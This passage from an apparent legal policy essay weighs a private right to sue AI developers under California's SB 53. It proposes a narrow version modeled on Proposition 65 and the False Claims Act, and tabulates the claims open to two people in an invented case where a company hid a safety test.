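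Opponents can point to California's experience before 2004, and to the danger that rivals will use the courts against each other. Musk owned a competing AI company when he sued OpenAI, although that doesn't prove his claims were wrong. A more serious objection is that companies might publish less. If any sentence in a risk report could lead to a lawsuit by a stranger, lawyers would cut the report to the minimum that SB 53 requires. Unlike an attorney general, a plaintiff who hopes for a settlement has little reason to overlook an honest mistake in an unusually frank report.

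A narrow right to sue would be better than either extreme. It should cover false statements and unreported incidents, but not general claims that a model is dangerous. A possible template is California's Proposition 65, which requires businesses to warn people about certain toxic chemicals. Private plaintiffs can enforce it without having suffered any harm, but they must first give the attorney general and local prosecutors 60 days' notice, and they can't proceed if one of those officials is already pursuing the case. Critics complain that many of these lawsuits end in quick settlements that mainly pay lawyers. A version for AI should therefore also let the attorney general ask a judge to dismiss weak cases, as the federal government can under the False Claims Act. An attorney general who wanted to protect a company could abuse this power, but would at least have to give a judge their reasons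 in public.

### The invented case in court

Neither the woman nor her ex-colleague can sue merely because the company hid the test. Each possible claim would require a further fact:

| Claim | What they would need |
|---|---|
| SB 53's civil penalties | Nothing would help, since only the attorney general can sue |
| Unfair competition | Money lost because of the misleading report, such as a subscription bought in reliance on it |
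| Securities fraud | Shares bought or sold at a price that the false statement had affected |
| Breach of charitable trust | A gift to a nonprofit developer for a specific purpose |
| False Claims Act | A federal contract for which the company misrepresented the test |

If there is such a contract, he would be a much better relator than her, provided he can describe the test and what the company told the government about it. Her single message probably wouldn't satisfy Rule 9(b). She also shouldn't rush to file before him, because nobody else can bring a related case based on the same facts while hers is pending, so a weak complaint from her could delay his.

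If there is no federal contract, the insider can help most by offering the attorney general a declaration about what he saw. The person who received his message could add her own, confirming when she received it and what it said.
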